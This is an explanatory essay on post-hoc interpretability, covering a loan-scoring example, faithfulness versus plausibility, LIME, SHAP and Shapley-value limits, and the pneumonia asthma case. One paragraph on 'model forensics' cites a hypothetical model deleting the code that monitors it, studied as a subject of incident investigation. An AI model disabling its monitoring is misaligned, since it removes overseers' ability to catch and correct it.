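# Forensic interpretability: explaining trained models after the fact

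## What it means to explain a model after it is trained

Forensic interpretability, which most researchers call post-hoc interpretability, is the practice of explaining a machine-learning model after it is trained. Developers build whatever model predicts best, and then they, an auditor or a regulator examine it to find out why it produces its outputs. In the rival approach, interpretability by design, developers limit what they build from the start so that people can read the model directly. Lenders, hospitals and courts already act on the outputs of trained models, and the choice of approach affects how they can explain their decisions.

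A lender might use a trained model to estimate the probability that an applicant will repay a loan, based on a few facts about them. The lender rejects anyone below 85%. One applicant gets 57%, is rejected, and wants to know why.

### From a family of functions to one model

The model is a function f that takes a list of numbers x describing the applicant and returns the estimate f(x). Before training, the developers choose a model class, which is a family of functions such as linear models, decision trees or neural networks of a given layout. Training then searches the class for a function that fits past loans whose outcomes the lender knows. Given past applicants x₁ to xₙ, outcomes y₁ to yₙ and a penalty L for each wrong estimate, it looks for the f that minimizes the average of L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ). For a linear model or a neural network, training does this by adjusting numbers called parameters.

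Suppose the developers choose logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, notes that the credit-scoring company FICO trains its models this way and cites interpretability as a reason. With invented weights, the lender's model might be:

s = 4 − 3 × (debt ratio) − 0.7 × (late payments) + 0.1 × (average age of accounts in years)

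f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The applicant has a debt ratio of 0.6, three late payments and accounts that are two years old on average. A clerk with a calculator can work out that this gives s = 0.3 and a probability of 57%, and that the late payments lowered s by 2.1. Without them, s would be 2.4, the probability would be 92%, and the applicant would have received the loan.

If the developers instead use a neural network on the same three inputs, each unit in its first layer takes a weighted sum of all the inputs and passes it through a nonlinear function. Each unit in the next layer does the same with the outputs of the first, and a final unit produces the estimate. With two layers of 100 units, the network has 10,601 parameters. A weight of −0.31 between two units can't be interpreted in terms of debts or late payments until one knows what both units respond to, and that may be hard to describe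 simply. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that single neurons in large networks often respond strongly to several concepts that people would consider unrelated.

The lender, at least, can print every weight, so secrecy is not its obstacle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that writing down every step of the calculation always gives a complete but trivial explanation of a network's output. This is a formal proof that this x produces this f(x), but it is close to useless because it is neither short nor in terms that anybody thinks in.

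### Restricting the model or explaining it separately

One response is interpretability by design, which means restricting a model's form or training so that people can read part or all of how it computes its output. Logistic regression is a severe restriction. A milder one is an additive model, which has the form F(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, so the lender could plot one curve for debt ratio and another for late payments, and each curve could bend to fit the data.

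The words "part or all" in that definition matter because many designs constrain only part of the model, as Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) observe in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*. They cite networks that answer questions about a text by assembling a small program, such as "find the numbers, filter them, take the largest". Anyone can read the program, but each of its steps is an ordinary, unreadable neural network.

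The other response is a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of the trained model f produced after training, without changing f. We can write it as g = E(f), where E is the explanation method and g might be a list of scores, a sentence, a simpler model or a set of similar past cases. For a single applicant, the method also takes the input x, so g = E(f, x). The lender's network would produce the same estimates if nobody computed g, so developers can pick any model class and still offer explanations.

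The field's standard classification comes from Lipton's 2016 paper. He distinguished transparency, meaning some understanding of how the model works, from post-hoc explanation, and divided transparency into three kinds. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation from the input and parameters in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and operation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Training can be proved to converge to a unique solution for linear models, but deep networks have no such guarantee in advance.

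A model can satisfy one of these notions without satisfying another. If the lender's logistic regression had 5,000 inputs, training would still converge, but no clerk could simulate the model. Lipton did not consider linear models or decision trees inherently interpretable, because a big enough one can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Decomposability is fragile too. In his example, a linear model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or a negative weight, depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy and weak immunity.

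Lipton listed four kinds of post-hoc explanation: explanations in words, visualisations, accounts of how a model behaves around one input, and explanations by example. For the refused applicant, an explanation by example might be the five past borrowers whose activations (the numbers the network computes on the way to its output) are closest to the applicant's. Lipton added that the division between transparency and post-hoc explanation is not absolute, because some post-hoc analyses try to establish what particular parameters do, which is a question about transparency.

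Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) propose a newer, causal test in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*. They call a method intrinsic, meaning interpretable by design, if its readable parts are used to compute the output, so that modifying them changes the output. The lender's formula passes because changing the weight on late payments from −0.7 to −0.2 raises the applicant's probability to 86%, just enough for the loan. If the lender instead used the network, and a separate program reported "late payments: −0.7" as an explanation, editing that report would not change the refusal.

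Some designs only partly satisfy the test. A concept bottleneck is a layer of human-named concepts that a prediction has to pass through, but developers sometimes add a side channel that carries further information around it to preserve accuracy. Gao and colleagues classify these hybrids as intrinsic designs, while granting that the readable part matches the computation less closely. That seems fair, but an applicant cannot tell from the label alone how much of the decision went through the readable part.

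### What an explanation covers and what it requires

The applicant asked about one decision, but a regulator would more likely ask how the lender treats applicants in general. Researchers call an account of a single output a local explanation and an account of the whole model a global one. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), a survey of methods for language-processing networks, adds a level in between for explanations of one output class. Here, such an explanation would describe what characterises refusals as a group.

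In the logistic regression, the same three weights serve both the applicant and the regulator, but in the network a single explanation may not serve both. Late payments might weigh heavily for someone with new accounts and hardly at all for someone with old ones, so a local explanation may not apply to the next applicant. Lipton warned of this problem with image classifiers, where changing a single pixel can produce a very different map of which pixels matter.

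Methods also differ in how much access they need. The least demanding only query the model, for example by submitting the same form with two late payments instead of three and seeing how the estimate changes. A consumer group could do that from outside, if the lender allowed it. Other methods compute gradients, the rate at which the output changes as each input changes slightly, so they need a differentiable model. Still others need every weight and operation, which usually means the investigator must work for the lender or have its cooperation.

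A method is model-agnostic if it needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so it works on any model class. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of explanation methods for models that combine text, images and other data, describes such methods as needing no access to the model's parameters. Many post-hoc methods are model-agnostic, but Madsen, Reddy and Chandar stress that they do not have to be. A method that works only on neural networks can still be post-hoc. Model-agnostic methods are generally less precise than methods that exploit a model's particular structure, according to *Transparent AI* (2025).

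### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose the lender writes to the applicant that three late payments caused the refusal. The explanation sounds sensible, but it may not be true of the network. Researchers use "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people and "faithfulness" for how accurately it describes what the model computes.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that it is dangerous to mistake a persuasive explanation for an accurate account of how a model reached its prediction. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual grounds. If the explanation is persuasive but wrong, the judge may be worse off than with none. Training a second model to imitate explanations written by people can easily produce such explanations,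 because the training rewards resemblance to human reasons and nothing in it ties the text to the first model's computation.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people to rate explanations does not help judge whether they are faithful, because anyone who could tell would already understand the model. They also reject testing faithfulness by whether people make better decisions with an explanation. Their counterexample is a fictional system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers that came with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

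Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, such as erasure. If late payments drove the refusal, removing them from the input should change the estimate a lot, and removing the supposedly unimportant inputs should barely change it. Redundancy can make this test misleading. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) explains how this happens with the internal parts of a network. When two parts do the same job, removing either one has little effect, so both look unimportant unless researchers remove them together.

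When the explanation is itself a model fitted to imitate the complex one, called a surrogate, another test is to count how often the two models agree. But they may reach the same outputs in different ways. Suppose the network also receives the applicant's postcode and relies heavily on it, while the surrogate relies on income. If postcode and income are correlated in the lender's data, the surrogate might match 98% of the network's decisions and still give the applicant a false reason.

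Ayonrinde and Jaburi would call that surrogate behaviourally faithful. They reserve the term explanatory faithfulness for a much stricter standard, under which an explanation's intermediate steps must match the network's own activations layer by layer. A list of important inputs has no intermediate steps to compare. The standard an explanation has to meet presumably depends on its use. The surrogate is enough for a lender who wants to forecast next month's refusals, but not for an applicant who suspects discrimination by neighbourhood.

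None of these tests settles whether an explanation is faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, concludes that validating faithfulness remains an open problem, because the available measures rest on different assumptions and their results vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg had already advised against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will be wrong on some inputs, and the useful question is whether it is faithful enough for a given task or range of cases. They apply the same standard to models described as inherently interpretable, since that description is also a claim that has to be checked.

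### Where mechanistic interpretability belongs

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a network by studying its parameters and activations. Researchers look for circuits, small parts of a network that carry out one behaviour, and test their findings by intervening, for example by switching off a component and measuring what changes. They mostly study finished models, so the method is post-hoc in its timing, and Gao and colleagues classify it as post-hoc explanation.

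Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat mechanistic interpretability as a third category, separate from interpretability by design and post-hoc methods. They argue that post-hoc methods look for accounts that correlate with a model's behaviour and may be just-so stories, whereas mechanistic work tries to recover a structure that exists inside the network. Kadem and Zheng also separate the three, but acknowledge that the categories overlap and that one technique can serve different purposes. They classify a picture of which words a language model's attention components weight most as post-hoc, and the removal of such a component to see what breaks as mechanistic. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) instead divides the field by stage of training, into intrinsic interpretability before training, developmental interpretability during it and post-hoc interpretability after it.

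Part of the trouble is that people use the word "mechanistic" in different ways. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) identifies four uses. The narrow technical sense requires a causal claim, while a broader one covers any study of a model's internals. The word can also refer to a particular research community or to the whole field of interpretability. Someone using the narrow sense will see a large difference between a circuit and a list of important inputs, but someone using the broadest sense will not. The dispute seems to be mostly about labels, but it also involves one real question, which is whether evidence from inside a network makes an explanation more faithful than evidence from its inputs and outputs.

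"Post-hoc" is the usual term in the literature for explaining a trained model, and "model forensics" has lately come to mean something narrower. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, uses it for the follow-up investigation after a model has done something alarming, such as deleting the code that monitors it. The investigators want to know whether the system knew it was acting against its user's intent or caused the harm by mistake. They start from the model's written reasoning and from reruns of the incident under altered conditions. *Model Incrimination*, a conference abstract on the same research, uses a harsher term for this work in its title. A lender's explanation of a refusal, by contrast, concerns how a function gets from an input to an output, and it can leave intent aside.

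## LIME and the argument for a free choice of model

The lender has to choose between a formula that a clerk can check and a neural network that may predict repayment better. Supporters of post-hoc explanation think it can have the network and still answer the applicant. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, made the case in a short position paper. Their reasoning runs roughly like this:

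1. Most real applications need an accurate model, however complex it turns out to be.
2. On many tasks, any model simple enough to read is noticeably less accurate than the best one available.
3. Developers can explain any model after training by studying its inputs and outputs, and this leaves its predictions unchanged.
4. The resulting explanations are good enough for the people who rely on them.
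5. So developers should pick whichever model predicts best and produce the explanations separately.

Explaining a trained model does not change its predictions. Lipton listed as an advantage of post-hoc methods that they apply to opaque models "without sacrificing predictive performance", and Madsen and colleagues call this a guarantee in their survey of methods for language-processing networks. But the guarantee covers only the model's accuracy, and the explanation can still be wrong. Lipton warned in the same paper that people who optimise explanations to satisfy an audience may end up with plausible but misleading ones. He compared this to admissions decisions that officials attribute to "leadership" or "originality" when the real reason is race or gender.

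Ribeiro and colleagues argue that readable models lose accuracy, and give the example of judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. The vocabulary alone is too large for a short list of rules or a small decision tree, and words such as "not" change the meaning of other words. They expect the same difficulty with images and sound.

"Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning" argues for a free choice of model but says less about whether the explanations are good enough. It acknowledges that law or ethics may require an exact explanation in some domains, where a black box may be unacceptable or even illegal. It also accepts that an interpretable model is preferable when it is just as accurate, so the argument depends heavily on how often that happens.

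### The price of restricting the model

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, give a formula for what a restriction costs. Let H be the class of all models that the developers might use, and let H_I be the part of it that people judge to be interpretable. The risk R(h) of a model h is the probability that it misclassifies a new case, and R*(H) is the lowest risk that any model in H achieves. The price of restriction is then

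R*(H_I) − R*(H) ≥ 0

The price is never negative, because every model in H_I is also in H, so a search of H can find the best interpretable model too. The formula works with any definition of interpretability that lets somebody sort the models into interpretable and uninterpretable ones without looking at the training data.

Suppose the best possible network misclassifies 10% of the lender's applicants and the best possible logistic regression misclassifies 12%. With that gap of two percentage points, the regression makes 1,000 more mistakes among 50,000 applicants. The argument works only if the gap on the lender's own task is large enough that closing it is worth more than being able to read the model. The advantage networks have over simple models in recognising photographs doesn't help the lender. If the gap on loans is close to zero, as some researchers have found for credit and criminal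 records, the lender gains almost nothing from the network and takes on the problem of explaining it.

The formula also compares the best models in each class, and training rarely finds those. Dziugaite and colleagues call the shortfall the estimation error, meaning the risk of the trained model minus the lowest risk in its class. The difference that the lender would observe is therefore

price of restriction + (estimation error in H_I − estimation error in H)

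A larger class of models usually makes it easier to fit accidents of the training data. If the lender has only a few hundred past loans, it might end up with a network at 15% error and a logistic regression at 13%, even though the best possible network has 10% error and the best possible regression 12%. The estimation errors are then five points and one point. As the number of past loans grows well beyond the capacity of the larger class, both estimation errors shrink towards zero, and the regression ends up two points worse than the network. So the case for a free choice of model should be strongest where data are plentiful.

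Requiring a readable model can also make an accurate one too hard to find, even when a readable model could in principle be just as accurate. Dziugaite and colleagues borrow an example from learning theory, in which a rule has the form "A or B or C" and each letter stands for a list of yes-or-no conditions that must all hold. A person can read such a rule, but no efficient algorithm can learn rules in this form unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false. An algorithm can efficiently learn an equivalent rule if developers accept one written as a very long list of conditions.

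One of their examples of an interpretable class is a problem for the argument that the choice of model is free. They suggest that H_I might contain every model that a simple surrogate approximates well. Requiring a faithful post-hoc explanation then restricts the model too, because some networks have no simple and faithful explanation. This restriction is probably milder than requiring logistic regression, but the same formula applies to it. Developers have an entirely free choice of model only if they will accept whatever degree of faithfulness they get.

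### What separate explanations offer in practice

Some arguments for post-hoc explanation have little to do with accuracy. A bank cannot restrict the design of a model it has already used for years or bought from a vendor. This situation is common. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75% of firms already used AI and that third parties supplied a third of all use cases. If the vendor lets the bank submit inputs and read the outputs, the bank can produce explanations without access to the model's weights.

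Madsen and colleagues add that post-hoc methods suit existing bank regulation, which requires banks to audit their models after building them. They also suit court cases, where someone may need to explain a decision long after the model made it. Interpretable models often have to be designed separately for each task, and Madsen and colleagues report that companies rarely do this.

Ribeiro and colleagues describe three kinds of flexibility that come from separating the explanation from the model. One is model flexibility, which lets developers use any class of model. It also makes models easier to replace, since the lender could install a better network next year and keep sending applicants letters in the same format. If it had instead used a list of rules and then switched to an additive model, its staff would have had to learn to read curves.

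Flexibility of explanation means fitting the explanation to its reader. An applicant may want to know what to change, while an engineer looking for a fault also needs the evidence that counted against the prediction. Readers also differ in how many rules they will accept. Ribeiro and colleagues cite one case in which users found 41 rules overwhelming and another in which a user worked through 29,050. Developers who build the rules into the model must choose a number before training.

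Flexibility of representation means the explanation can use different features from the model. Many language models turn each word into an embedding, a long list of numbers that mean nothing individually. A logistic regression on those numbers would have one weight for each, and nobody could interpret the weights. A post-hoc explanation of the same model can instead assign weights to the words.

This also lets developers compare very different models. For the sentence "This is not bad.", Ribeiro and colleagues explained the predictions of a logistic regression on single words and a recurrent neural network on sentence embeddings. Both explanations were bar charts with one weight per word. The network's chart gave both "not" and "bad" positive weights, because only the two together made the sentence positive.

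Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledge that local explanations of a flexible model can seem to contradict one another, and that users find it harder to correct a black box than a model whose parts they can edit. Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega (2021), in *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, a survey for practitioners, add that model-agnostic methods can be slow on complex models and that the explanation varies with the sample of inputs used to compute it.

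### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, in *Why Should I Trust You?* as a way to explain a single prediction of any classifier. LIME fits a simple surrogate model to the classifier's behaviour around one input. The boundary between "positive" and "negative" may be far too irregular for a straight line to fit overall, but a line may fit well enough in one small region.

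In the earlier example, "This is not bad.", LIME first describes the sentence as a list of parts that a person would recognise, here four words, and writes it as x′ = (1, 1, 1, 1), where 1 means that the word is present. It then perturbs the input thousands of times by deleting words at random, which produces fragments such as "This is bad" and "not bad". For a photograph, the parts are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words.

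Next, LIME queries the model. It converts each perturbed list z′ back into an input z of the kind that the model accepts and records the output f(z). It also gives each fragment a weight for its nearness to the original:

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D measures the distance between the two inputs, and σ controls how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows. A fragment missing one word gets more weight than one missing three.

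Finally, LIME fits a linear surrogate g to the recorded outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues write the general objective as

ξ(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where G is the family of allowed surrogates, L measures how badly g matches f near x, and Ω penalises complicated surrogates. For linear surrogates,

L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

and Ω rules out any surrogate that uses more than K words. Finding the exact minimum is too slow, so LIME first selects K words with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes most weights to zero, and then fits the weights of those K words by least squares. The weights are the explanation.

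In 2016, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, using 5,000 perturbed inputs. Explaining a prediction by Inception, an image network from Google, took about ten minutes.

Ribeiro and colleagues name two situations in which LIME fails. First, the parts of the input chosen for the explanation may not capture what the model responds to. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no set of patches can explain why, because the tint covers the whole image. Second, the model may be so irregular that no linear surrogate fits it even close to the input. LIME can measure how well the surrogate matches the model's outputs on the perturbed samples, so users can be warned when the fit is poor.

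"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, tested the faithfulness of its explanations on logistic regressions and decision trees trained to use at most ten words for any product review. The words that mattered were therefore known, and LIME recovered more than 90% of them on average. This is good evidence that LIME works on small models. But people could already read those models, and a large network has no comparable list of important features to check LIME's explanations against.

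LIME's most persuasive results concern debugging. The researchers trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it correctly classified 94% of the posts held back for testing. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". The word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples were about atheism. On ordinary web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3%. A second version, trained after the researchers removed many of these accidental clues, scored lower on the newsgroup test, at 88.6%, but higher on the web pages, at 69.0%.

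Ribeiro and colleagues then showed explanations of both classifiers to crowd workers with no expertise in machine learning. Most of them picked the one that did better on web pages, even though the other had higher newsgroup scores. A simpler explanation method also led most workers to the right choice, though LIME did better. In a further experiment, workers improved the bad classifier over three rounds by deleting words that seemed irrelevant to them. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average, so each improved classifier took just under eleven minutes in total.

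### Huskies, wolves and snow

The same paper contains an experiment that became a standard illustration of why explanations matter. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on only 20 photographs, which they chose so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" when a photograph had snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise. They had built in this shortcut to see whether people would notice it.

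The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, one was a husky on snow labelled "wolf", and one was a wolf without snow labelled "husky". The researchers asked whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then the students saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again. Three independent evaluators judged whether each answer mentioned snow or the background.

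| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the experiment is small and has no comparison group. Some students might have noticed the snow on a second look without any explanation, especially after questions about how the classifier worked. The shortcut was also easy to show, since snow fills a visible region and LIME highlights regions. The result supports the modest claim that people who can recognise a bad reason will often spot one when a faithful explanation shows it. It provides little evidence about how often LIME would be faithful on a classifier whose flaw nobody had planted.

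The bad classifier was itself a logistic regression, the kind of model that the lender could check with a calculator. It was still not interpretable, because its inputs were activations from inside Inception and its weights meant nothing to a reader. The students needed an explanation in terms of the picture.

### Shapley values and SHAP

LIME's users have to choose a distance, a value of σ and a limit on the surrogate's size, and different choices can produce different weights. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, wanted a principled choice. They noticed that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction as a sum, with a starting value φ₀ plus one contribution φᵢ for each feature that is present. They then asked which contributions would satisfy three conditions:

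- Local accuracy: the starting value and the contributions add up to the model's actual output.
- Missingness: an absent feature gets a contribution of zero.
- Consistency: if a model changes so that a feature matters at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, the feature's contribution does not fall.

Once somebody has decided how to define the model's output when a feature is absent, only one set of contributions meets all three requirements. These are the Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a payoff among cooperating players. Lundberg and Lee called their version SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations.

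To compute a Shapley value, one can start with no features and add them one at a time in some order, noting how much the output changes at each step. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders, as *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) explains. Written over sets instead of orders, with M features in a set N, this is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

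where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known.

For a linear model with independent features, the formula reduces to the feature's weight times the difference between its value and the average. In the lender's logistic regression, each late payment lowers the score s by 0.7. If the average applicant has one late payment, the refused applicant's three contribute −0.7 × (3 − 1) = −1.4. The earlier figure of −2.1 is also correct, but it compares the applicant with somebody who had no late payments.

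The number of sets doubles with every added feature, so calculating Shapley values exactly soon becomes impractical for models in general. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if a particular formula replaces its nearness weights. They named this version Kernel SHAP, and it only needs to query the model. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced a much faster exact method for models made of decision trees. It explains a prediction from 1,000 trees over 100 features in 0.08 seconds, but it is not model-agnostic because it needs access to the trees themselves.

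### Two models with the same explanation

Shapley values can hide differences that matter greatly to the person asking. Suppose one lender refuses applicants who have both high debt and late payments, and a second refuses applicants who have at least one of these problems. Let x₁ = 1 mean high debt, x₂ = 1 mean late payments, and an output of 1 mean refusal. The first model is "x₁ AND x₂" and the second is "x₁ OR x₂". Both lenders refuse an applicant with both problems, at (1, 1). The baseline is an applicant with neither, at (0, 0), whom both lenders accept.

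With two features there are only two orders to average over:

| Order | AND: x₁ | AND: x₂ | OR: x₁ | OR: x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ first, then x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x₂ first, then x₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Both lenders would tell the applicant that debt and late payments contributed equally, with a score of 1/2 each. But the applicant could get the loan from the AND lender by clearing either problem, and from the OR lender only by clearing both.

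Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021) prove in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* that v(S) measures sufficiency, meaning how reliably the features in S produce the outcome by themselves. A feature's Shapley value is therefore the average amount by which adding it increases the sufficiency of a random set of other features. That average is the same whether either problem alone is sufficient for refusal (OR) or both are necessary (AND).

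LIME does separate the two models. If an input with one feature removed gets half the weight of the original, and an input with both removed gets a quarter, the regression assigns each feature 2/3 under AND and 1/3 under OR. The models differ only on inputs with one feature missing, which LIME weights more heavily than the empty input. The trade-off is a loss of local accuracy. At (1, 1), LIME's surrogate outputs 0.89 for the AND model and 1.11 for the OR model, though both models output 1.

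Four queries are enough to determine the model's behaviour completely here, because there are only four possible inputs. Information is lost when the four outputs are compressed into two scores. With 20 yes-or-no features there are 1,048,576 possible inputs, so an investigator has to sample and summarise, and any short summary will give some different models the same description.

Even in principle, queries cannot distinguish two networks that compute the same function in different ways. One network might compute AND by multiplying its two inputs, and another might add them and check whether the total exceeds 1.5. They always agree on yes-or-no inputs, so any method that only queries them must explain them identically. Sarpong and Commey's (2026) survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, lists this property, called "implementation invariance", among the axioms that researchers use to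 compare methods. It seems reasonable for an applicant, who cares only about the decision, but it is a limitation for anybody who wants to know what happens inside the network.

### How defenders of Shapley values respond

One response is that people expect equal scores. Lundberg, Erion and Lee showed 34 crowd workers a small decision tree in which fever and cough together raised a patient's risk of disease from 20 to 80, but neither did so alone. They asked the workers to divide the 60-point increase between the symptoms. Most split it equally, as SHAP does. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) collected similar judgements from 33 people for AND, OR, exclusive-or and sum functions, and compared several explanation methods with the consensus.

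These studies help justify the way Shapley values divide credit, but they don't address the applicant's difficulty. The workers could see the tree, while the applicant has to work backwards to the model from the scores alone. Agreement with intuition is also evidence that an explanation is plausible, not that it is faithful to the model.

A better response is to report more than one number per feature. Lundberg and colleagues also proposed SHAP interaction values, which separate what two features do together from what each does alone. For two features and the baseline (0, 0), the total interaction is

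f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0)

The interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 for AND and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for OR. Each separate effect is 0 for AND and 1 for OR. A reader who knows that a positive interaction means "only together" and a negative one means "either will do" can tell the lenders apart.

Scoring pairs of features makes the explanation longer, since 100 features form 4,950 pairs, and pair scores may still not be enough. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) proves a theorem about what such scores conflate, using a function that outputs 1 when an odd number of its three inputs equal 1. If each input is equally likely to be 0 or 1, knowing two of them doesn't help predict the output. But at (1, 1, 1) the standard interaction score for each pair is 1/4, so the score spreads a three-way effect over pairs that have no effect of their own. Scores for triples would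 fix this case, but 100 features form 161,700 triples.

Watson and colleagues would drop the averaging and report sufficient sets directly. Their algorithm searches for the smallest sets of features that produce the outcome with at least a chosen probability. For the AND lender it would return debt and late payments together, so the applicant knows that clearing either one is enough. For the OR lender it would return each separately, so the applicant knows that both must be cleared. This method also works by querying the model, which confirms that the problem with the equal scores comes from how the query results are summarized. *The Struggles of Feature-Based Explanations* (2020) likewise treats Shapley values and minimal sufficient sets as answers to different questions, and suggests that people have missed the difference because the two often identify the same features.

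Defenders can also object to the baseline. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes assumptions and that anyone who publishes scores should state the baseline and the rule for absent features. In the lenders' case, the tie disappears under a different baseline. If the baseline is an applicant with late payments but low debt, (0, 1), the AND model gives debt a score of 1 and late payments 0. The OR model gives both 0 because it would refuse that applicant too. If the baseline is an average over applicants, with all four combinations equally common, each feature scores 3/8 under AND and 1/8 under OR.

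So the identical scores partly reflect the choice of (0, 0) as the baseline. I think this is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it doesn't help an applicant who receives the two scores without being told the baseline.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) constructs functions whose exact Shapley values are nonzero for irrelevant features and zero for relevant ones. Other researchers have proved that no attribution method can meet every reasonable requirement at once.

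### Use in 2025 and 2026

LIME and SHAP remain in common use. In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey described feature attribution as one of the main ways people deal with complex predictive models, and named SHAP and LIME among its leading methods. *midr* (2025), a paper on another technique for explaining black-box models, calls the Python library shap the most widely recognised implementation of SHAP. Firm numbers on use are harder to find. Carrillo and colleagues counted 3,236 citations for the LIME paper and 1,212 for the SHAP paper in June 2020, but these counts are weak evidence of how many banks or hospitals run the software today.

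The Swiss banking law site cdbf.ch advises banks to include SHAP and LIME tests in an independent review of their AI systems, and to train staff in the limitations of such techniques.

That advice responds to *Managing explanations* (2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks. The paper suggests that regulators may have to accept a trade-off between explainability and performance. They could allow a complex model that performs better but is hard to explain, if the bank adds adequate safeguards. If a model helps set how much capital a bank must hold, regulators could restrict it to certain kinds of risk or set a minimum for its output. This case for a free choice of model is more cautious than the one Ribeiro and colleagues made in 2016, because it relies on safeguards where explanations are inadequate.

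## Pneumonia risk: an error that an additive model made visible

In the mid-1990s, a medical research project sought to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks made the best predictions, but the researchers could not interpret them. They judged the networks too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression instead, as Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015).

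The warning came from a program that learns if-then rules, which the project was also testing. On one of the pneumonia datasets, it produced the rule that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that kept asthma patients alive.

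The researchers inferred that the networks had picked up the same pattern. They could have corrected it, for instance by deleting the asthma feature, but they worried that they had no good way to find other errors of this kind. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive aggressive treatment and so look safe to send home.

The researchers gave up some accuracy by choosing logistic regression over the neural network. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. On one dataset the network reached 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77, while on another the gap was only about 0.02. Logistic regression had the asthma error too, but anyone could fix it by changing one weight. In a later talk, Caruana (2017) argued that a model would not be safe to use until a human expert could understand and edit it, even if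 it had an AUC of 0.95 on data from a million patients.

### A model made of curves

Caruana and colleagues returned to the second dataset two decades later with a generalized additive model, or GAM. Like the additive model that the lender could have used, it adds up one curve per feature. They then added terms for some pairs of features, which makes it a GA²M:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

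Here y is 1 if the patient died, E[y] is the predicted probability of death p, and β₀ is a constant. The function g converts the probability to log odds, log(p / (1 − p)). Logistic regression is the special case in which every fⱼ is a straight line and there are no pairwise terms.

Training fits the single-feature curves first. Each curve is a sum of many small decision trees that use only that feature, so it can bend or jump to fit the data. Training then ranks all pairs of features by how much they reduce the remaining error and keeps the best few. The pneumonia data have 46 features and therefore 1,035 pairs, of which the model kept 10, for a total of 56 terms.

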